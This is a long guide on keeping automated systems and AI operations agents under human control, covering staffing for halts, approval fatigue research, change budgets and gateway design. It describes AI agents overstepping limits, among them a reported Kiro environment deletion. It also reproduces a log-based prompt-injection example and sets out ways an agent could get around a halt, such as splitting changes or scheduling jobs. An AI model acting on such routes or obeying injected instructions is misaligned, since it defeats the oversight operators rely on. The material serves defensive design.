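| 20 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 23 | 96% | 55 minutes |

At 12 requests an hour, a manager could easily conclude that four operators are too many. Then a common fault halts 120 systems at once. With $N$ requests, $s$ minutes for each and $c$ operators, the last case is finished after

$$T = \frac{N s}{c} = \frac{120 \times 10}{4} = 300 \text{ minutes}$$

The operators need five hours to finish all 120 cases, and the average system waits more than two and a half hours for its case to be finished. If 12 ordinary requests an hour keep arriving, the operators need ten hours to clear the backlog. If every system can run safely in its fallback mode for one hour, the operators will reach only 24 of the 120 in time.

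The company would need 20 operators to finish all 120 within an hour. Few companies will pay for 16 extra people who have nothing to do on most days. Four operators could manage it if each case took two minutes, which may be possible if the handover gives them the right information.

Combining requests helps even more. If all 120 systems have halted for the same reason, one person can investigate the cause and make one decision for the group. Waymo now tells its cars when a region has a power cut, so they send fewer requests about traffic lights that have lost power. A group decision is riskier because one mistake affects every system, so it should be applied to a few systems first.

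Where grouping isn't possible, the order matters. The system with the least time left should usually come first, even if another system's request came earlier. An article from Stanford CIS, a research centre at the university's law school, notes that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could depend on which car moved first.

The queue should also have an alarm. Waymo has added one for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. On 20 December, the suspension came 55 minutes after the surge. A written rule could have shortened this delay, for example by stopping new trips in an area once the expected wait passed two minutes. A company should also compare the largest number of systems that one fault could halt with the number its staff can take over in time, and repeat the comparison whenever the fleet grows.

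### What a handover has to deliver

An operator may spend much of the ten minutes finding out what is happening. The automation can save that time by giving the operator five kinds of information. The table shows each kind for the water plant in the earlier example, where the automation halts at 3 AM.

| Information | What the operator might read |
|---|---|
| Current state | Tank full at 600 cubic metres and steady; pumps deliver 100 an hour |
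| Recent changes | Controller slowed pump 2 at 2:40 AM and again at 2:50 AM |
| Still in motion | Valve 7 is closing and needs six more minutes |
| Time left | Demand rises at 6 AM; tank empty by about 10 AM |
| Safe options | Start pump 3 by hand, or switch to the float switch |

Recent changes come early in the list because one of them may have caused the halt, and they should include changes made by people as well as by the machine. Actions still in progress are easy to forget. An operator who sees valve 7 half open may send it a second command while it is still carrying out the first, and an AI agent may have started a long database job that continues after the agent stops. The list should also say which limit the system will reach first and when, preferably as a clock time because that is easier to use than a duration.

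The safe options let people act before they have a full diagnosis, as Oak Ridge found that operators tend to do anyway. Each option needs a visible sign of whether it worked. When a plant wants to rely on people, the NRC checks for such a sign and considers how long staff would need to recover from a mistake. It also checks the route they have to take, the conditions along the way, and any helpers or equipment they need. These checks are worth copying for a pumping station in a flood.

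The information must not depend entirely on the automation that has just failed. Azure's host agents reported a software bug as a hardware fault, and an AI agent's summary of its own work can be just as wrong. Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion to send operators the most important readings through direct wiring and use software displays only for the details. For a cloud service, the nearest equivalent is a separate monitoring system with its own login and network connection.

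### Staffing and drills

Someone has to be available to take over and able to run the process. Bainbridge's first choice was to let operators run it by hand for a short period in every shift. This is practical in a water plant where a mistake has mild consequences, and it also tests the manual controls. Where it's too dangerous or disruptive, staff need a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but staff need a realistic one to learn fast and precise reactions.

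Operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to cover general strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence. Instructors can at least choose faults that are new to the trainees. Drills should also include failures of the tools operators normally rely on, such as the alarm display or the AI agent's own summary. Salem's trials omitted this kind of complication.

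Managers need to time the drills from the first alarm until the system is stable, and include night shifts and the least experienced crews. If a crew meets the deadline in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still be about one in four. In a rough risk estimate from 1982, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an accident, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. By the earlier rule of thumb, a company would need about 300 successful drills in a row to support a failure rate of one in 100. A person on call should therefore not be the only protection against a disaster.

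The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without a new rule. It judged that plants had dealt with the problem through better training, plant-specific simulators and risk studies, and emergency procedures that start from symptoms rather than a diagnosis. These measures cost money, which is hardest to justify where the automation rarely fails. Bainbridge considered it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training.

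## Make the sign-off a real check

A sign-off protects the system only if the person giving it would refuse a bad request, and people often approve one.

Anthropic, an AI company, tested this with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before many actions by default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers refused only 13.6 percent of these commands. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

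The testers were not working on their own projects, so engineers in charge of a live system, who have more to lose, might do better than 13.6 percent. The low stakes don't explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, though, since they were the same throughout. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

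### Why people approve bad requests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, so even they got most of these cases wrong.

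People also accept errors to save effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't have to. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. An approval screen creates the same problem if approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation.

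Fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and a later figure is 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent if one request in a hundred were bad. A better sign of fatigue is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

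Experienced users skip approvals more often than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, as The Decoder reports. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This can work for code, because an earlier version is easy to restore, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

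Even an alert reviewer may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these cases, and an uninformative prompt to 31. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a setup script but not what the script will do to the files.

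Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action.

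The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line differences between old and new code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without careful review. These developers may simply be more careful, but the result is still useful for design because a diff gives a reviewer something definite to check.

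Attackers could exploit all these weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Two disputed episodes at Amazon

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an AWS system used by customers was down for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's summary of that report. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that AI errors had caused two recent outages. The Stack quotes the employee as calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

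Amazon blames user error instead of AI. It says an engineer had broader access than expected because they were using a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). The company says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. It calls the claim of a second outage entirely false. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say how long the interruption lasted or mention the reported deletion.

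The two accounts of the December outage are compatible on the main point. If Kiro deleted the environment, it needed permission to do so, so the outage would have required both the tool's choice and the misconfigured role. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. Approving access is also not a review of the changes made with it, since a colleague who approves access in the morning does not see a deletion that afternoon.

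The other dispute concerns outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, and reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a wider tightening of the rules.

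Amazon says the reports of a new approval requirement are false, and it told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Nobody appears to have published results of the reported rule.

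Whether a change needs sign-off should depend on how much damage it could do, not on who wrote it. Such a rule might have caught the wiki incident, which a rule for AI-written code would have missed. Requiring senior staff to approve every change also creates a queue. If eight engineers each make five changes a day and one senior colleague spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, the reviews take ten hours a day.

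### Whether approval prevents failures

DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, provides the strongest argument against sign-offs. It found that teams that needed approval from an outside board delivered more slowly and had no fewer failures. This is a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up such boards. Still, anyone who proposes another approval step should have a reason to expect a better result.

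A staged halt requires approval rarely, and only when a count or a rule gives a reason for it. The reviewer can also be someone who knows the system and has time to study the request. A board that meets to approve routine changes has none of these advantages.

Some evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans presented for their approval, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with a plan, although they may reject one because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no bias in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found it much weaker. But the radiologists in Dratsch's study were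 also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions affected them badly.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also gives reason for doubt. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated AI assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| How people gave permission | Average requests per person | Unauthorised actions blocked |
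|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18 | 60% |
| Decided only what an automatic check passed on | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules first | 11 | 40% |

People who answered fewer requests did not block more of the unauthorised ones. Those who wrote standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" in 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Perhaps they felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm that. They felt no less in control than the other participants, so a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence that they are blocking unauthorised actions.

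The decisions in Yan's experiment took only about two minutes in total and involved no real money or files, so the results are weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. They do suggest that asking for approval less often won't be enough by itself. None of these studies compares routine approvals with rare, well-informed ones on live infrastructure, so operators have to test their own reviewers.

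### Which changes need a sign-off, and who gives it

Sign-off should be mandatory for changes that nobody can undo or could cause a disaster, changes that would use up the change budget, and each step of a restart. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* proposes somewhat stricter tiers. It lets agents read data freely but requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Requiring a reviewer for every low-risk change is too much when an agent makes six a minute, so a change budget suits those changes better.

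Fixed rules should decide which tier a request belongs to. AWS warns against leaving this to an AI model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could use that text to make a dangerous request look minor.

One sign-off can cover many changes if its limits are exact. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory equipment and asks for approval once per series of experiments. The approval screen lists the samples the agent may use, the objective, the maximum number of injections and the fixed method. Software then checks every step against these limits without asking again. These automatic checks are essential because someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a single command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. A typing error in one command caused Amazon's 2017 storage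 outage.

The person who signs should know the affected system, have the authority to refuse, and not be the one who requested the change. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it. An operator can act on this finding by not giving the sign-off to whoever is promoting the AI tool.

A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each catches a share $d$ of bad changes, together they catch

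$$1-(1-d)^2$$

Two reviewers who each catch 60 percent of the problems would together catch 84 percent if their checks were independent, but real checks rarely are. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the ones auto mode blocked. Adding the testers to auto mode would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

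Two people who read the same misleading summary can easily make the same mistake. The second reviewer should therefore inspect the system directly and decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer. This takes a lot of staff time, so it makes sense mainly for irreversible changes that affect many people, such as deleting the only backup or changing the chemical dosing for a whole town.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is sensible, because auto mode's checker missed 17 percent of an earlier set of 52 dangerous actions from real use. But the test with paid testers suggests that a quick look at a command won't catch many of the actions the checker misses.

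### What the reviewer needs to see

In the earlier example, an AI agent had used 90 of the 100 points in its change budget when it asked to remove another 2 percent of capacity. If it manages 500 servers, the approval screen might contain the following.

| Information | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Exact difference | Servers 141 to 150 leave service; 460 in service becomes 450 |
| Predicted effect | Tonight's peak needs about 430 servers; spare capacity falls from 30 to 20 |
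| Running total | 90 points used (20 restarts, 10 settings, 8 percent of capacity); this request makes 100 |
| Rollback plan | Return the ten servers to service; takes 12 minutes; rehearsed last month |
| Evidence | Traffic forecast made at 2:00 PM today |
| Expiry | 3:30 PM, or earlier if any server fails |

The exact difference should come from software that compares the present state with the proposed one, because the agent's description may be wrong. The running total helps the reviewer see whether a request that looks reasonable on its own is one of too many, as in the leap-day outage. The request should also include the date of the evidence, which might have alerted Amazon's engineer to the outdated wiki. If the change cannot be undone, the rollback line should make that clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

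The agent's reasons are less useful than these facts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely too much on AI, but reduced over-reliance when the answer was easy to check. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from auto mode's checker so that Claude can't talk the checker into a bad decision. A human reviewer may need to know why the agent proposed the change, but the screen can show the facts before the reasons.

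*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The approver could first enter how many servers the service can spare that evening, and only then see the request for ten. This would be tedious 50 times a day but is reasonable for a few important decisions a week.

Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The reviewer should also be able to approve a smaller change, such as five servers instead of ten. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. A refusal therefore has to cover the outcome as well as the command. If the reviewer refuses to let the agent take more servers out of service, the agent should not be able to get the same result by lowering a capacity setting. Repeated refusals should trigger a halt. Auto mode, for example, returns to manual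 approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### If nobody answers, and when approval expires

If nobody answers an approval request, the change should not go ahead. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager. If they don't answer either, the system applies a safe default, usually blocking the change. Without a time limit, the agent could wait indefinitely while everyone assumes someone else is dealing with the request.

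The time limit depends on how long the fallback mode can last. If a tank will run dry in four hours and the backup reviewer needs an hour to reach a decision and half an hour to carry it out, the request has to reach that person within two and a half hours. Protective actions should not wait for a sign-off.

An approval also has to expire, because it is a judgement about the system at a particular moment and can go out of date, as the delayed program's check did in Amazon's outage of October 2025. Suppose that at 2:30 PM the reviewer approves removing ten servers, and at 2:50 25 others fail. Carrying out the approved change would then leave 425 servers in service, 5 fewer than the evening peak requires.

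An approval should therefore expire at a set time, after one use, or when the system changes in a way that affects the decision. Software outside the agent has to enforce this.

Some routine operations justify a standing approval that covers future requests of the same kind. AWS advises operators to limit each approval to a specific command or resource, keep it revocable, and require new confirmation for riskier operations. It is easy to make the limit too broad. Some Claude Code users had allowed the tool to run any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

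The record of each decision should include the time and what the reviewer's screen showed. Otherwise, investigators can't tell a careless reviewer from a misinformed one. Only 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

### Test reviewers with planted faults

Approval records can't show how many bad changes got through unnoticed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that operators should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, and whether the system recovers, none of which can be judged from the presence of an approval button.

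An operator can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some, much as Anthropic's vendor did. The operator occasionally inserts a request with a known error among the real ones and records whether the reviewer refuses it. The control software must discard these test requests even if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not when.

The planted faults should resemble the mistakes the operator fears most. One request might name the wrong pump, another might remove ten times too much capacity, and a third might rely on last year's forecast. Some should look harmless alone but push the running total too high. If all the planted faults are obvious, the result will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes.

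Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, a detection rate of 60 percent. With $n$ faults and a detection rate $d$, the approximate 95 percent margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

For 12 out of 20, this gives a margin of about 21 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from 39 to 81 percent. If the same reviewer catches only 8 of the next 20, the drop to 40 percent could easily be due to chance.

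| Planted faults | Margin of error at a 60% detection rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21 percentage points |
| 50 | 14 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 percentage points |
| 400 | 5 percentage points |

The formula fails at the extremes. If a reviewer catches all 20, the formula gives a margin of zero, but by the earlier rule of thumb the reviewer could still be missing up to about 15 percent.

Planting more faults makes the estimate more precise but also changes the behavior it measures. In a team that handles 400 real requests a year, 20 planted faults will hardly affect how people work. With 100, a fifth of all requests would be tests, and reviewers would probably look harder than usual. A small team can combine the results of several reviewers or add practice sessions in a simulator, though people may also be more alert there.

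The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults reviewers missed. If they caught 60 percent of the planted faults and found 9 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real faults, of which they missed 6. This estimate works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The margin of error on the detection rate alone puts the total between 11 and 23.

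The operator also has to count good changes that reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate. These refusals delay work and may lead staff to avoid the reviewer.

A low detection rate is a reason to check the screen and the workload before blaming the reviewer. If reviewers catch changes that are too large but miss changes to the wrong target, for instance, the screen may display target names badly. If they do worse late in a shift, the operator can send fewer requests or change reviewers sooner. Until the rate improves, each approval should cover a smaller change, so that a mistake does less damage.

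## Enforce the halt outside the AI agent and test it

An AI agent can bypass human sign-off if it has another way to change the infrastructure, and it can exceed its change budget if it can reset the count of its own changes. The halt therefore has to run in software that the agent can't alter, and the operator has to test it before relying on it.

### What AI agents do in operations today

Some agents mostly read and diagnose. Amazon's Kiro team, which makes the coding tool at issue in the disputed outage of December 2025, uses an agent to investigate alarms from its own service. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read data and that its access to the team's cloud accounts is read-only. When an alarm fired at 2:33 AM one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds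 later, and the engineer on call decided what to do. This is the company's own account, and the incident it features went well.

Two large cloud providers sell agents that can also make changes. AWS says its DevOps Agent mainly finds the causes of problems and recommends repairs. Since August 2026, operators have also been able to tell it to act, but actions that create or modify resources are off by default, according to AWS's *What's new*. AWS's *Document history* lists new guidance from 2 December 2026 on running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling it back.

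Microsoft's equivalent, the Azure SRE Agent, by default proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Microsoft recommends this mode for production systems and critical infrastructure. In autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of event where they consistently approve the proposals. That may be too little evidence, because ten good proposals in a row, like ten successful drills, are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. Consistent approval may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading the proposals.

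The early agents that Yang and colleagues tested in 2025 succeeded in every monitoring trial but in only 67 percent of equipment updates, even with the best interface for each task. Those models are long out of date, but a wrong deletion is still worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a person can ignore the diagnosis. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring when more is at stake, when an action can't be reversed, and when the agent has more freedom to choose its tools.

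### How agents differ from older automation

In the leap-day outage, the Fabric Controller followed a fixed routine for failed servers, and an engineer could read the code to see what it would do. An AI agent chooses its action each time. Microsoft says its agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting something in one case and adding capacity in another, and that the agent can run any Azure operation available from the command line. Nobody can list everything such an agent might do, so a halt that counts only restarts will miss many faults. Actions that nobody has classified should use a lot of points or wait for approval.

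An agent may also follow instructions hidden in text that it should only read, which researchers call prompt injection. In an example from *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an attacker who controls one program in a cluster makes it log an instruction for any agent reading the logs to free capacity by shutting down the checkout service. A conventional controller would ignore the instruction, but a language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data and may obey. The paper recommends dividing the work between two agents. One reads the logs but can't change anything, and the other plans changes from the first agent's summary without seeing the raw text, though the summary can still be misleading.

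Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake at once. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all of the 30 prominent agents it studied relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Suppose each of ten agents has a 1 percent chance of misreading a certain log. If their errors were independent, all ten would almost never misread it together, but if they share a model, the chance that all ten misread it could be close to 1 percent.

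The Kiro team stores each correction in shared memory and adds it to every future session, so a wrong correction would reach all of those sessions too. For difficult judgements, the team asks models from three companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. This helps catch errors that only one model makes, but agreement is weak evidence if all three have read the same misleading log.

### What the gateway does

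The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Its central safeguard is a gateway, a program that every action must pass through. The agent has no direct network connection to the cluster's controls. Tool servers, which are separate programs behind the gateway, hold the credentials and carry out the changes.

The gateway sorts requests by risk. It lets the agent read data immediately. It also lets the agent submit written proposals without waiting, because a person reviews them before they take effect. A direct change to a production system waits for approval. The cluster's own control software then checks each change again, in case someone has misconfigured the gateway or stolen credentials.

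The rules for that second check are easy to get wrong. The paper's sample rule applies only to accounts in the part of the cluster where the agents run. But in the paper's architecture, the tool servers make the changes from another part, under their own accounts, so the rule would not cover them. The rule protects the cluster's control software but not the part where the gateway runs. The paper calls its samples illustrative and elsewhere applies the rules to tool servers too. Other layers of the design may protect the gateway. Even so, an agent that manages servers may well manage the ones its gateway runs on, so the operator should explicitly forbid the agent to change those servers.

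#### One count for all agents

The gateway also keeps the count where the agent can't change it, and it has to reserve points before a change starts. Suppose agents sharing a budget of 100 points have used 80, and five of them each request a 5-point change at the same moment. If the gateway compares every request with the 80 points already used, all five pass and the total reaches 105. If it reserves the points for one request before it checks the next, three go ahead and the total reaches 95. Either of the other two would bring it to the 100-point limit, so both wait for a person.

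*Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent and each session its own budget instead of one shared total. This is a weakness where new sessions start automatically, as in the Kiro team's software, which starts one for every ticket. If a similar system could make changes and had to call a person at the tenth change in a session, a single fault that opened 50 tickets would allow 450 changes, nine per session, before the system called anyone.

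When a custom agent in the AWS product approaches the limit on how much text it can process at once, it automatically delegates to a subagent with the same tools. The gateway should count the subagent's changes towards the original job and the shared total.

Sharing a record between agents is practical. Somarouthu describes a tracker that creates a single ticket when ten agents are watching the same incident. It uses conditional writes, which succeed only if a set condition holds, such as no other agent having written first. A gateway can reserve points in the same way.

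#### Changes already in progress

At the threshold, the gateway refuses new changes from every agent that shares the budget. The agents can still read data, so they can help with the diagnosis. Changes already in progress are harder to handle. If agents make six changes a minute and each takes five minutes, about 30 are in progress at any moment. The gateway counted these changes when they started, so they don't exceed the budget, but they keep altering the infrastructure for up to five minutes after the halt.

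Cutting off access immediately could leave a change half done. If an agent replaces a virtual machine by destroying the original and then creating a new one, a halt between those steps would leave no machine. The gateway should treat the replacement as one change, which it can cancel before the original is destroyed but must finish afterwards. For each kind of change, the operator has to decide in advance when it becomes too late to cancel. The remaining steps have to be stored outside the agent, because the agent may have failed.

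#### Approval of one exact change

A person's approval of a waiting request must cover only that request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties the approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's name and the exact inputs, so if the agent changes one server number, the hash changes too. Before carrying out the request, the gateway recalculates the hash and refuses if it differs or if the approval has expired.

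A hash fixes the words of a request but not what they refer to. A request to install "the latest version" has the same hash after someone publishes a new version, so the request should name a specific version.

If the gateway can't read the count, it should refuse all changes. Protective actions then need a separate route with its own limits, so that a broken gateway doesn't block them.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports no measurements. Its evaluation is four attacks worked through on paper and a table that matches threats to safeguards. Most parts of the design are established security practice, which makes it a reasonable starting point, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works as a whole.

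### Pausing one agent and pausing all of them

International guidance on AI agents calls this requirement interruptibility. People must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. Reversal is the hardest part, because an agent's changes remain after it stops. The company that built the agent may have no access to the infrastructure, so the infrastructure's operator usually has to reverse the changes.

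*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes staged halts for large groups of agents that trade services with one another. The mildest step slows particular agents or makes their transactions more expensive, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents and one group taking an unusual share of the resources. Full operation resumes only after the problem has been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained. The system also tracks delegated work, so that stopping one agent can also stop its helpers.

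This closely resembles a staged halt, but nobody has tested it, and Tomašev and colleagues want their agent markets kept separate from critical infrastructure. Pausing everything non-essential is simpler in those markets than in a water plant, where someone first has to decide what is essential and plan a fallback mode for running it without the agents.

Existing products often offer less. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four others, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, could act autonomously but had no documented stop. For some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. An operator who has to stop every agent to deal with a faulty one is likely to hesitate.

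The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025 and covers general-purpose agents, not specialised infrastructure tools. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the controls. Some of the 20 documented stops may work badly, and some of the other products may have a stop that their makers never documented, so a buyer should try the control.

### How an agent might stay under a limit

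AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so a designer can't assume that an agent will respect the purpose of a limit.

An agent can get around a halt without planning to deceive anyone. If the gateway refuses to let it remove 10 percent of capacity, the agent may try removing 2 percent five times. A change budget that counts points for each percent removed catches this, but other workarounds are harder to block. An agent could wait for the count to reset, write a scheduled job that makes the changes later, or edit a file that another program applies. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the system enforces approval steps for Azure infrastructure operations but not for other actions. Any of those other actions that can change the infrastructure indirectly needs its own check.

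In such cases, the gateway may receive only one harmless request, or none. The operator therefore has to count effects on the infrastructure as well as requests. A separate program that the agent can't reach should read the infrastructure's own logs and regularly compare the equipment's current state with its last known state. The gateway gives each approved change a number, and the program looks for changes without one.

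Suppose the gateway allows 40 points of changes in an hour and the logs show 52, leaving at least 12 points unexplained. Some may be manual work by staff, who should record their changes too. The threshold for unexplained changes can be very low, because even one may mean that the agent has a way around the gateway. The program has to match changes one by one instead of comparing totals, because the totals would still agree if 10 points of approved changes failed and the agent made 10 points of changes by another route.

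Counting effects can't replace the gateway, because the program detects a change only after it has happened. The two work best together, because the gateway blocks the changes it can detect and the second count catches any it missed.

Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring from agents to prevent them from exploiting it. This is easier than hiding a threshold from staff or traders, but an agent can still estimate the limit from the requests the gateway refuses. The operator should also check how the totals are distributed. If 60 jobs finish with 95 to 99 points and only 10 with 90 to 94, the agents are probably adjusting their work to the limit. That may be harmless planning, but someone should check what the agents left out or did by another route.

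No count catches every harmful change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* acknowledges that rules can't judge whether a permitted action is wise.

### Test the halt before deployment

The operator should first test the halt on a copy of the system, and then on a small part of the real one with a small change budget. Each test should record three things:

- **Time to stop** runs from the moment the total reaches the threshold until the last automated change ends.
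- **Changes that slipped through** are those that started after the halt or without a reservation. Testers should count them in the infrastructure's own logs, because a faulty gateway may not record them.
- **Time to human control** ends when a named person has carried out one safe action and confirmed that it worked.

| Test | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trip each threshold | Make harmless changes until the total reaches each step, with one agent and then with several at once | The system slows, pauses and stops in the planned order |
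| Cut the connection | Disconnect the agent at every step of a long change | The tool server finishes or reverses the change |
| Trip several halts at once | Halt every system that one fault could affect, including at night | Staff take control of each before its fallback mode runs out |
| Remove a safeguard | Switch off a gateway rule | The second check refuses the change |
| Invite avoidance | Give an agent a task that needs more than its budget, and hide an instruction in a log | Either the gateway or the count of effects halts the agent |

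The first four tests don't need an AI agent. A simple script that sends forbidden requests is better, because an agent that happens to behave well doesn't test the gateway. The earlier rule of thumb requires about 300 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of about 1 percent. The script can run them in ten hours, at two minutes each.

Repeating a test won't reliably reveal faults that depend on rare timing, like the one in AWS's address automation. Testers should deliberately cut the connection at each step, as well as the link between the gateway and its count. Drills with staff are too expensive to repeat 300 times, so the operator should base its plans on the slowest drill.

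The next table shows imaginary results for a group of servers that can run safely in fallback mode for 60 minutes.

| Test | Time to stop | Changes that slipped through | Time to human control | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reaches 100 points | 2 seconds | 0 | 12 minutes | Pass |
| Five agents reach 100 points together | 3 seconds | 1 | 13 minutes | Block |
| Connection cut while replacing a server | 6 minutes | 0 | 15 minutes | Pass |
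| Eight systems halt at night | 4 seconds | 0 | 75 minutes for the last one | Block |

The second test fails because of a single change. The gateway should refuse every such change, so even one shows a fault. The third test passes despite the long time to stop, because the tool server was finishing the replacement as planned. In the fourth, the software worked but the staff were too slow. The operator could put fewer systems under the agent's control, add staff or extend the fallback.

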